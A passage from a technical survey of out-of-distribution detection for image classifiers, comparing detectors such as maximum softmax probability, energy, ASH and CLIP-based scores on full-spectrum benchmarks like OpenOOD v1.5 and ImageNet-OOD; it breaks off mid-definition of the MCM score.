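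Made-up numbers can illustrate the subtraction. A house-number digit looks unlike MNIST, so both of its log-probabilities are low, say −40 for the features and −30 for the style, and its SEM score is −10. A letter in the style of MNIST might have the same −40 for the features but −5 for the style, so its score is −35. SEM accepts the digit and rejects the letter, although p(x) is the same for both. But an unknown object in a very strange style, with −70 for the features and −55 for the style, scores −15, almost as high as the digit.

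| Score | DIGITS near / far | OBJECTS near / far | COVID near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 36.1 / 54.9 | 71.6 / 72.3 | 21.7 / 29.7 |
| Energy | 31.6 / 54.2 | 65.9 / 67.0 | 45.5 / 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8 / 67.5 | 72.5 / 74.4 | 80.0 / 82.4 |
| SEM | 88.5 / 69.7 | 75.7 / 78.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 |

*AUROC in percent, with clean and shifted images of known classes counted as ID.*

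With MNIST as the only ID set, the maximum softmax probability reached 99.4% against images of clothing. It fell to 39.7% after Yang and colleagues added the house numbers and scanned digits to the ID set. On the COVID benchmark, the same score ranked a random bone X-ray or CT scan above a random chest X-ray almost four times out of five.

SEM improves most on near-OOD images, but on DIGITS little of the improvement comes from subtracting the style term. Without that term, log p(x) already reaches an AUROC of 87.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 88.5% for the full score. Subtracting the style term helps more on far-OOD images, where it raises the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. On OBJECTS, the gains are modest, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SEM accepts more near-OOD images than the energy score does (86.8% compared with 82.7%).

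SEM also discards useful information when style separates known from unknown images. With only clean MNIST images as ID, its AUROC against textures is 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for the maximum softmax probability. The independence assumption is also doubtful for natural photographs, because colour and texture often help identify the class. Yang and colleagues tested SEM with small networks on small tasks, so their results don't show how well it would work on ImageNet.

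### OpenOOD v1.5: the test on ImageNet

OpenOOD v1.5 applied full-spectrum detection to ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, though not all of them could run on ImageNet-1K. The methods were post-hoc scores, data augmentation, and special training methods with or without examples of unknown images. The main classifier was a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy on standard photographs.

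The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (here only plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how hard their images were to detect, because near and far are difficult to define by meaning when there are 1,000 known classes.

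The ID set contains 45,000 clean validation images, 30,000 images from ImageNet-R, 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 from ImageNet-C, sampled evenly across its corruptions and severity levels. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A are not in the test. Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors on clean ID images and a small set of unknown images, so no shifted images influenced the settings.

#### Pooled AUROC is a weighted mean

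Suppose that an ID set has several parts, with n_i images in part i and N images in total. A randomly chosen ID image comes from part i with probability n_i/N. If it does, the probability that it scores above a random OOD image is the AUROC of that part. Adding up these cases gives:

AUROC of the pool = Σ (n_i/N) × AUROC of part i

In OpenOOD's test, the weights are 47.4% for clean images, 31.6% for ImageNet-R, and 10.5% each for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. Nearly half of the full-spectrum result therefore repeats the standard result, and ImageNet-R counts for three times as much as either of the other shifted sets.

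The identity can also be used to remove the clean images from the published results. The shifted sets contain 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images, so the AUROC for the shifted sets together equals 1.9 times the full-spectrum AUROC minus 0.9 times the standard one. The next table uses this calculation, with standard figures from Zhang and colleagues. The full-spectrum figures are averages of the results for each OOD set in *Ranked Activation Shift*, and they match those Zhang and colleagues printed for three of the detectors.

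| Detector | Near-OOD: standard | Near-OOD: full-spectrum | Near-OOD: shifted only | Far-OOD: standard | Far-OOD: full-spectrum | Far-OOD: shifted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 85.2 | 72.3 | 60.7 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 57.5 | 40.4 | 89.6 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 39.2 | 89.5 | 73.4 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 59.9 | 44.2 | 93.7 | 82.8 | 73.0 |
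| ASH | 78.2 | 60.5 | 44.6 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 46.0 | 37.6 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 60.5 |
| RMDS | 77.0 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 61.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 51.8 | 34.5 | 90.2 | 76.0 | 63.3 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 52.5 | 34.9 | 92.7 | 80.1 | 68.8 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 90.3 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 49.9 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 75.9 |

*AUROC in percent with a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. The "shifted only" columns assume that each detector kept the same settings in both tests.*

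On the shifted images alone, every detector in the table except GradNorm has a near-OOD AUROC below 50%. Nearest neighbours and ViM fall to about 35%, so a random shifted image of a known class scores below a random near-OOD image about two thirds of the time. Both detectors have a higher pooled AUROC, 52%, because it includes the clean images.

The result for ImageNet-R alone is probably even worse. Among the shifted images, ImageNet-R has a weight of 60%, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 have 20% each. If those two sets are no harder than ImageNet-R and no easier than clean ImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-R is between 28% and 47%. This fits Averly and Chao's finding that a fixed threshold accepted more near-OOD photographs than renditions of known classes.

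#### Which detectors fall most

On near-OOD, ViM, nearest neighbours and energy each lose more than 19 points between the standard and full-spectrum tests, while GradNorm loses 10. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score perform almost equally well on clean images, but the softmax probability is four points better once the shifted images are included. This would be expected if new styles often lower all the logits together.

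RMDS and the plain Mahalanobis score use the same kind of distance, but RMDS does much better in both near-OOD tests. It leads by 11 points on shifted images, only about half its lead on clean ones. Subtracting the background score therefore improves the detector generally, and nothing in the table suggests that it specifically corrects for style.

The ranking of the 19 post-hoc detectors with near-OOD results also changes, with GradNorm rising from thirteenth to first and ASH dropping from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. On far-OOD, ASH stays first. GradNorm's success depends on the classifier, since Averly and Chao found it useless with the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

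Averages over far-OOD sets can also hide large differences between the sets, so a detector can do well on average because of one easy set. ViM's AUROC falls from 98.0% to 93.1% against Textures, but from 89.6% to 72.2% against iNaturalist. The features of a surface close-up are apparently so far from those of any object that even a rendition of a known class seems in-distribution by comparison.

Zhang and colleagues single out MOS, a training method that arranges the known classes in a two-level hierarchy, as the detector with the smallest fall. Its near-OOD AUROC drops from 72.9% to 66.2%, which corresponds to 60% on the shifted images alone, the highest of any detector in the table. Some weak detectors lose fewer points than MOS because they start closer to the 50% expected by chance. For example, Gram, which looks for abnormal correlations between features, falls from 61.7% to 56.3%.

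Zhang and colleagues also built a smaller test from the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, with a ResNet-18. The near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability falls from 83.3% to 54.4% on this test, about twice the drop on ImageNet-1K. Part of the difference arises because all 30,000 ImageNet-R images stay in the test while the other ID sets shrink to 200 classes, so ImageNet-R makes up at least two thirds of the ID images. The larger drop therefore does not show that detectors are more fragile with fewer classes.

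#### What OpenOOD's FPR95 measures

Because OpenOOD treats OOD images as the positive class, its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. Like the pooled AUROC, it is a weighted mean over the parts of the ID set, so the same calculation can give separate values for clean and shifted images.

With near-OOD images, the maximum softmax probability has a published false-positive rate of 65.7% in the standard test, where the known images are all clean, and 78.4% in the full-spectrum test, which adds shifted ones. These rates imply that it flags about 90% of shifted images. ReAct does better against far-OOD images, but the gap between clean and shifted images is wider. When it detects 95% of unknown images, it flags 26% of clean known images and 71% of shifted ones.

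Under the more common convention, FPR95 is not a weighted mean, because adding shifted images moves the threshold itself.

#### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of its images. Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods in combination with three scores.

| Training | Maximum softmax probability | GradNorm | SHE | Accuracy on the ID pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
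| No special augmentation | 60.8 / 72.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 | 61.2 / 83.0 | 54.4 |
| StyleAugment | 62.1 / 74.4 | 65.3 / 81.6 | 66.6 / 82.6 | 55.4 |
| AugMix | 63.1 / 74.6 | 67.1 / 81.3 | 69.7 / 83.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment | 63.5 / 75.4 | 65.7 / 76.3 | 68.3 / 78.9 | 57.8 |
| PixMix | 62.5 / 73.5 | 61.1 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 77.0 | 57.3 |

*Full-spectrum near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC and classification accuracy, all in percent.*

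AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC by 8.5 points. This was the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test. StyleAugment helped SHE less than AugMix did, although it uses photographs repainted in artistic styles and so seems better suited to ImageNet-R.

The gains do not carry over reliably to far-OOD images. PixMix lowered GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC by 13.5 points even though it raised the classifier's accuracy by three points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely less on features that only happen to occur with a class, but they do not explain the far-OOD losses.

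#### Transformers, CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for vision transformers over a ResNet-50 on standard OOD detection. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T classify about 81% of ImageNet correctly, five percentage points more than the ResNet. ASH and ReAct work much worse with these transformers than with the ResNet, while RMDS works better.

*Ranked Activation Shift* explains why ASH fails. A ResNet-50's activations are never negative, so the factor exp(Q/Q_p) always enlarges them. In ViT-B/16 the activations can be negative, and their sum Q may be close to zero or below it, in which case the factor no longer scales them as ASH-S requires. Averaged over the five OOD sets in the standard test, ASH-S reaches an AUROC of 89.7% with the ResNet and 22.7% with ViT-B/16. ASH's strong full-spectrum results therefore don't indicate how well it performs with other networks.

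Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv2 in the full-spectrum setting, using networks of the same size as a supervised ViT-B. They used CLIP zero-shot. For DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, they trained only a new last layer to classify ImageNet. With the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit as scores, CLIP was substantially better than the supervised network on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD images. DINOv2 was better on both. Both models were trained on far more images than the supervised network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of having seen more styles.

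### Full-spectrum results since OpenOOD v1.5

The largest published gain on OpenOOD's near-OOD test came from adapting CLIP. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) based their method, LSA, on the observation that clean and shifted images near the centre of their class in CLIP's feature space resemble each other more than images overall do. LSA fits a Gaussian distribution to the image features of each known class and draws many artificial feature vectors from it. It uses the most probable vectors as typical examples of the class and the least probable ones as substitutes for unknown images.

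LSA then learns a text prompt for each known class and several extra prompts for unknown content. It trains on 16 real images per class and the artificial features. Training pulls typical features towards the prompts of their class and away from the extra prompts. The main score is an energy computed from the image's similarity to the known-class prompts, minus the same quantity for the extra prompts.

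| Method on ImageNet-1K | Model | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| SHE with AugMix | ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| LoCoOp | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| LSA | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 78.2 | 86.9 |

*Full-spectrum AUROC in percent, as reported by Lu and colleagues.*

Lu and colleagues report that LSA improves near-OOD detection by 18.9 points over LoCoOp, an earlier method of learning prompts for CLIP. LSA beats SHE with AugMix, a stronger baseline in the same table, by 8.6 points. On far-OOD images, LSA matches ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50.

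The near-OOD and far-OOD results also come from different scores. For near-OOD images, Lu and colleagues add the MCM score, which is based on the image's highest similarity to any known-class prompt. On the 200-class test, LSA reaches 85.4% on near-OOD and 88.5% on far-OOD with MCM, and 82.4% and 91.0% without it. LSA beats LoCoOp on near-OOD with either score, but a detector that uses one score for all images can't reach both of the published best results, 85.4% and 91.0%.

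FPR95 values may not be comparable across papers in this literature. For ASH on near-OOD images, Lu and colleagues report 93.3%, while the results in *Ranked Activation Shift* average 77.6%. The two papers agree on ASH's AUROC to within rounding, so they probably use opposite conventions for the positive class.

Later work still uses OpenOOD's mixture of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which generates artificial unknown images with a diffusion model, reports consistently strong results on the 200-class version. *Ranked Activation Shift* (2026) tests a simpler change to an existing classifier. The method ranks an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average training activation of the same rank, so the largest becomes the average largest activation in training.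 The activations keep their order but take on the sizes typical of a training photograph.

Replacing activation sizes with typical ones should help if the main problem with renditions is that all their activations are too weak. Used with the energy score, this method raises the full-spectrum far-OOD AUROC from 73.4% to 78.9%. The near-OOD AUROC rises only from 56.6% to 57.3%, and on the shifted images alone it is about 40%, almost the same as for plain energy. One reason for the small gain may be that the method gives unknown photographs the same typical sizes. Another is that a rendition may activate different units, which replacing the sizes cannot correct. ASH still has the best average over the five OOD sets in this 2026 comparison on ResNet-50.

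Detectors show similar losses outside ImageNet. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) applied full-spectrum tests to aerial and satellite images, with 94 known classes and shifts between sensor types. Detectors based on a ResNet-50 and on CLIP both lost performance and often flagged known classes as unknown. Among the post-hoc scores for the ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability and maximum logit were relatively strong in nearly all domains, so more elaborate scores have not shown a reliable advantage when the images of known classes change.

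In their benchmark ImageNet-FS-X, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) split the ImageNet classes into known and unknown halves and included both in the shifted sets. The AUROC of nine CLIP-based detectors fell by 3.7 to 7.3 points compared with clean images. The detectors' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both the models and the unknown images differ from OpenOOD's, so the smaller losses could come from CLIP, from the matching styles of known and unknown images, or from both.

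*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) departs from the full-spectrum definition by treating ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as images that a detector should flag, because a network's predictions on them may be unreliable. Under that definition, a detector improves by giving renditions of known classes lower scores than clean photographs, which full-spectrum tests penalise. Classifier accuracy gives this position some support. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.2% of clean images and 54.4% of the full ID pool, which implies about 35% of the shifted images. But flagging every shifted image also discards the roughly one third that the classifier gets right.

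Detectors can perform poorly on shifted images even when the network's features still separate known from unknown classes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same severe corruptions to known and unknown images. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training images, such as Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of around 50% on their ImageNet benchmark. Lee and colleagues then used the true labels to find the average features of the known and the unknown test images, and scored each image by its position relative to the two averages. This gave a very high AUROC with and without corruption, which shows that the two groups remained separable after the corruption had moved both away from the training images. A working detector would not have those labels.

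## Experiments that separate new classes from new styles

Full-spectrum tests show that detectors give low scores to many known objects in unfamiliar styles, but not what a detector responds to when it correctly flags an unknown object. Most OOD test sets differ from ImageNet in both their classes and the source of their images. A detector that flags the plant photographs in iNaturalist may be responding to the unknown species or only to the unfamiliar kind of photograph, and AUROC does not distinguish between the two.

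*COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, attributes this problem to far-OOD sets and treats near-OOD sets as changing only the class. But Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who built the ImageNet-OOD dataset, argue that even hand-picked sets such as NINCO and OpenImage-O may differ from ImageNet in ways that a detector can exploit, because their makers did not follow ImageNet's collection procedure.

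Many OOD test sets also contain known objects by mistake. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of these sets, more than half of the images show an object from an ImageNet class. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts it as an error.

### How ImageNet-OOD changes the class and little else

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Both were collected in the same way, so their photographs should look alike. The hard part was finding classes that are really unknown. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific.

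They first removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower class in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, was removed because it includes ice cream. They also removed everything listed under animals and other organisms, where the tree is unreliable. For example, it does not record that cattle are herbivores.

That left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million checks. So they considered only classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as a coffee maker does with a microwave. This left 13,831 pairs to check, from which they chose 1,000 classes by looking at sample images.

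Next they removed classes that could reasonably count as known. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat should count as unknown. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 remaining images that most resembled ImageNet's validation photographs. At this stage they dropped "aqualung", because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including anvils, sitars and fried eggs.

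The published class list for ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, although ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes. The dataset therefore tests whether a detector rejects unfamiliar objects and foods, but not unfamiliar animals. ImageNet-R includes 31 dog breeds, so comparisons between the two datasets involve differences in subject as well as style.

### Equal distance from ImageNet, different scores

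The main experiment tests whether a new style lowers a score more than a new class does when both are equally far from ImageNet. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured distance with a separate ResNet-50 trained without labels, using MoCo-v2, on photographs collected to replace ImageNet for such training.

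An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier then supplied the detector scores. The AUROC for each subset is the probability that an ImageNet-1K photograph scores above a test image from that subset. A high AUROC is a success on ImageNet-OOD, but on ImageNet-R it means the detector gives known objects low scores.

The AUROC rose with distance in both sets. At similar distances, however, energy, ViM and ReAct gave lower scores to the known renditions than to the unknown objects. To measure the gap, the researchers fitted a line to each dataset:

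AUROC = β × distance + α

For energy, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and from 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The midpoints are 9.5 percentage points apart. The two datasets' intervals also do not overlap for ViM or ReAct, but they do for the maximum softmax probability.

### Does equal distance mean equal difficulty?

The comparison is fair only if the distance measures style and class equally well, and it may not. MoCo-v2 trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of an image, with alterations including blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. The network therefore learns to ignore some differences between drawings and photographs. A classifier that relies on colour and texture does not ignore them, so a rendition may be further from ImageNet for the classifier than the measured distance suggests.

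The nearest ImageNet image may also belong to a different class. A plush terrier could lie close to a photograph of a cushion, and that distance is a poor measure of how easily a classifier can recognise the terrier. In addition, α is the fitted value at a distance of zero, so the difference in α equals the gap at the distances of real images only if the two lines are parallel.

A flawed distance would affect every score, but it would affect the newer scores more because their AUROC rises more steeply with distance. It could therefore explain why they show a clear gap and the maximum softmax probability does not. Suppose renditions are really 0.1 units further away than measured. A score whose AUROC rises by 20 points per unit would then show a false gap of 2 points, while one that rises by 60 points per unit would show a false gap of 6. The experiment alone cannot rule out this explanation.

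In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured two distances instead of one. They learned a rotation of CLIP's features from short texts that varied either the name of the object or the description of the style. After the rotation, half of the features mainly describe the object and the other half the style. Classification accuracy on ImageNet-R was 66.8% with the object half and 0.8% with the style half, so the separation seems to work.

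Long and colleagues then sorted ImageNet-21K images into 64 subsets, using eight levels of class distance and eight levels of style distance from ImageNet-1K. With the maximum softmax probability as the detection score, AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level of class distance but fell by 2.0 points per level of style distance. They suggest that ImageNet-21K contains few drastic styles, and that mild style changes mainly make the object harder to recognize.

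The result changed when they generated images in 51 styles, including graffiti and cut paper.

| Score | ImageNet-21K: class | ImageNet-21K: style | Generated images: class | Generated images: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

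*Average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of class or style distance.*

A change of style can thus make an unknown object harder or easier to flag, depending on the strength of the change and the detector's score. A single distance cannot capture this, so images at the same distance may not be equally hard to flag. The table does not show that class matters more than style in general, because levels of class distance and style distance have no common unit. The benchmark also treats all test images as unknown, so it does not test whether a detector rejects a known object in a new style.

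GradNorm responds weakly to both distances on ImageNet-21K, so its small drop in performance in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test may reflect a weak response to any kind of change rather than a better ability to detect new classes.

### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with a probability of almost 100%. All four scores ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed the image, the ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with a probability of 98%, which ranked it above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score now ranked it above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. A modest change to an image can therefore lower these scores without changing the prediction, though one selected image is not enough to tell how often that happens.

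They also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so they argued that a detector working properly should score about 50% on every comparison with ImageNet. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred photographs as unknown and rated noisy photographs and ImageNet-R as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet images. Results were similar with two other network designs, except for the ViM detector on one of them.

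The test confirms that these scores can react to simple image statistics even when the network has learned nothing about classes. It also supports the design of ImageNet-OOD, since scores from even an untrained network showed no consistent difference in appearance between its images and ImageNet's. But it does not explain why trained classifiers give renditions low scores, because in untrained networks the scores for ImageNet-R shift in the opposite direction.

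### Known renditions against unknown photographs

The most direct evidence comes from comparing known classes in new styles with unknown classes in ordinary photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky made this comparison for nine detectors and averaged the results over 13 convolutional networks.

| Score | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | Clean ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Clean ImageNet vs OpenImage-O |
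|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.0 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Maximum logit | 40.4 | 41.0 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 38.9 | 39.9 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Max-Cosine | 36.3 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.8 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.9 | 26.3 | 39.7 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
| ViM | 35.9 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| ASH-B | 46.2 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
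| ReAct | 35.0 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 82.7 |

*AUROC in percent. The first set in each pair contains known classes and the second unknown ones.*

Every detector is below 50% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. With nearest neighbours, a random unknown photograph scores higher than a random sketch of a known object almost three-quarters of the time. The maximum softmax probability is closest to 50%. The ImageNet-R figures are close to those calculated earlier for OpenOOD's shifted images against near-OOD photographs.

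Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ignores how large the features are. It still reaches only 36.3% on ImageNet-R, so weak activations cannot fully explain the low scores. Renditions must also change the pattern of activations.

Some of these low scores are understandable, because classifiers mislabel most renditions. The researchers therefore looked at only the images that the classifier labelled correctly. They set each method's threshold to reject 75% of the unknown objects in ImageNet-OOD. Maximum softmax probability then rejects 18% of the correctly classified clean photographs and 42% of the correctly classified renditions. Energy rejects 19% and 61%, and ViM 22% and 69%. Nearest neighbours rejects 83% of the correctly classified renditions, which is more than the 75% of unknown objects it rejects.

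These results support the claim that the large changes of style in drawings and other renditions lower the scores more than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD do. They do not show that style has a larger effect than class in general, and for several detectors, ImageNet-C images lower the scores about as much as the new classes do.

### Where the newer scores gain their advantage

On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, ViM and ASH-B beat the maximum softmax probability by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points. The differences on ImageNet-OOD are +0.7, 0.0 and −0.3 points, and no detector gains as much as one point. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found a likely reason by examining the images on which the scores disagreed most. ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, and ASH-B tends to flag images that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both. Part of the advantage on OpenImage-O therefore probably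 comes from these texture-like and text-like images, although the two sets also contain different classes.

The small remaining gain on ImageNet-OOD comes from known images that the classifier gets wrong.

| Score | Correctly classified vs unknown | Misclassified vs unknown | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Maximum logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
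| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

*AUROC in percent. The correctly classified and misclassified images are clean ImageNet photographs, and the unknown ones come from ImageNet-OOD.*

The overall AUROC is the mean of the first two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. With a ResNet-50 that is right 76% of the time, moving from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit changes the result by

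0.76 × (−0.6) + 0.24 × 7.1 = −0.5 + 1.7 = +1.2 points.

The maximum logit is slightly worse at separating correctly classified photographs from unknown ones. Its whole gain comes from scoring misclassified photographs above unknown ones.

This is progress for new-class detection, because a misclassified photograph of a known class is still in-distribution, but it is a step backwards for failure detection, where the detector should also reject the classifier's mistakes. In failure detection, the maximum softmax probability scores highest on all five pairs of datasets. On clean ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD it reaches 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit. The gap is wider on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, at 76.1% compared with 68.9%.

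Even for detecting new classes, the maximum logit and energy lose their advantage over the maximum softmax probability when known classes appear in new styles. The classifier mislabels most ImageNet-R images, and these two scores rank ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes below photographs of unknown classes more often than the maximum softmax probability does.

### Wang and colleagues' benchmark

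Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) separated the two kinds of shift differently in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They tested covariate shift by comparing clean ImageNet with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and semantic shift by comparing it with new classes from ImageNet-21K, split into an easy and a hard group. They ran similar tests on birds, using unknown species for semantic shift and known species pasted onto new backgrounds for covariate shift.

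As in the matched-distance experiment, a high AUROC on ImageNet-R means that the detector gives low scores to renditions of known classes. Wang and colleagues count this as a success. They would prefer a classifier that stays accurate under the shift, but since accuracy usually falls, they want the system to detect the shift. Their example is a car that was trained to recognise objects by day and now drives at night.

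| Training and score (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum softmax probability | 80.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Standard, maximum logit | 86.7 | 67.9 | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| Standard, energy | 87.0 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Outlier exposure with Places, maximum logit | 80.5 | 61.8 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC15M, maximum logit | 82.0 | 64.1 | 79.4 | 72.6 |

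*AUROC in percent against clean ImageNet, averaged over five runs. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give an uncertain answer on extra images, here from Places or YFCC15M.*

The energy score is 6.5 points better than the maximum softmax probability at flagging renditions, but no better at flagging new classes. This agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results and does not depend on any measure of distance.

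Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend energy and the maximum logit, because these scores have the best averages. For the standard classifier, energy leads the maximum softmax probability by an average of 1.2 points across eight tests. That lead comes entirely from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, since the differences on the other six tests add up to almost zero. If flagging a known rendition counts as an error, the maximum softmax probability does better on the same figures.

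The paper's own combined metric, outlier-aware accuracy, supports the same conclusion. It measures how often a detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly or rejects an OOD image that the classifier gets wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, it is only slightly higher for the maximum softmax probability (0.661) than for energy (0.655).

The two studies agree less closely on ImageNet-C. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, new classes are easier to flag than corrupted photographs of known ones, but in the ImageNet-OOD study, the energy score separates the two groups hardly better than chance. The choice and severity of corruptions could account for this difference. In both studies, corruptions lower the energy score less than renditions do, so the finding about style does not extend to every covariate shift.

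Wang and colleagues also looked at where in a network the two shifts appear. They trained a small network on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Photographs of the other six classes produced nearly normal activations in the early layers and differed only in later ones. House numbers from another dataset produced unusual activations in the early layers, which in some cases became more normal in later ones. A score that uses only the end of the network does not show where in the network an image's activations became unusual.

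Outlier exposure did very well on small benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues got disappointing results with it on this one. With Places as the extra data, it lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-R by 6.2 points and raised it slightly on new ImageNet classes. Both changes would improve the score on a full-spectrum test. But outlier exposure did much worse on unknown bird species, and with YFCC15M it also did worse on new ImageNet classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect new classes but could significantly reduce its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift.

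### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the matched-distance experiment with different features, although later work relies on its conclusion. For example, Noda and colleagues cite the greater sensitivity to covariate shift as their reason for taking known and unknown classes from the same dataset.

The closest recent check is in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which tested how well post-hoc detectors flag covariate shift itself. Most reached an AUROC of only 54% to 59% on ImageNet-V2, so they barely distinguished it from standard ImageNet. They reached about 74% to 76% on ImageNet-C, and several feature-based detectors did significantly better on ImageNet-R. This supports the view that the detectors' response depends on the strength of the shift, but the test included no unknown classes for comparison.

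Other benchmarks still reward the behaviour that the ImageNet-OOD study criticises. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both count ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C among the shifts to detect.

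## CLIP-based detectors on all four variants

Most of the classifiers tested so far learned only from ImageNet photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and detectors can use it to compare images with words. Two such detectors, MCM and NegLabel, have published results on all four ImageNet variants. MCM compares an image only with the names of the known classes, while NegLabel also compares it with 10,000 words for other things.

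### From class names to a detection score

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. To classify without any training images, the user puts each class name into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a husky", and encodes it. CLIP chooses the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Most cosine similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

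Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a detection score called maximum concept matching, or MCM. If s_i is the image's similarity to known class i, the score is

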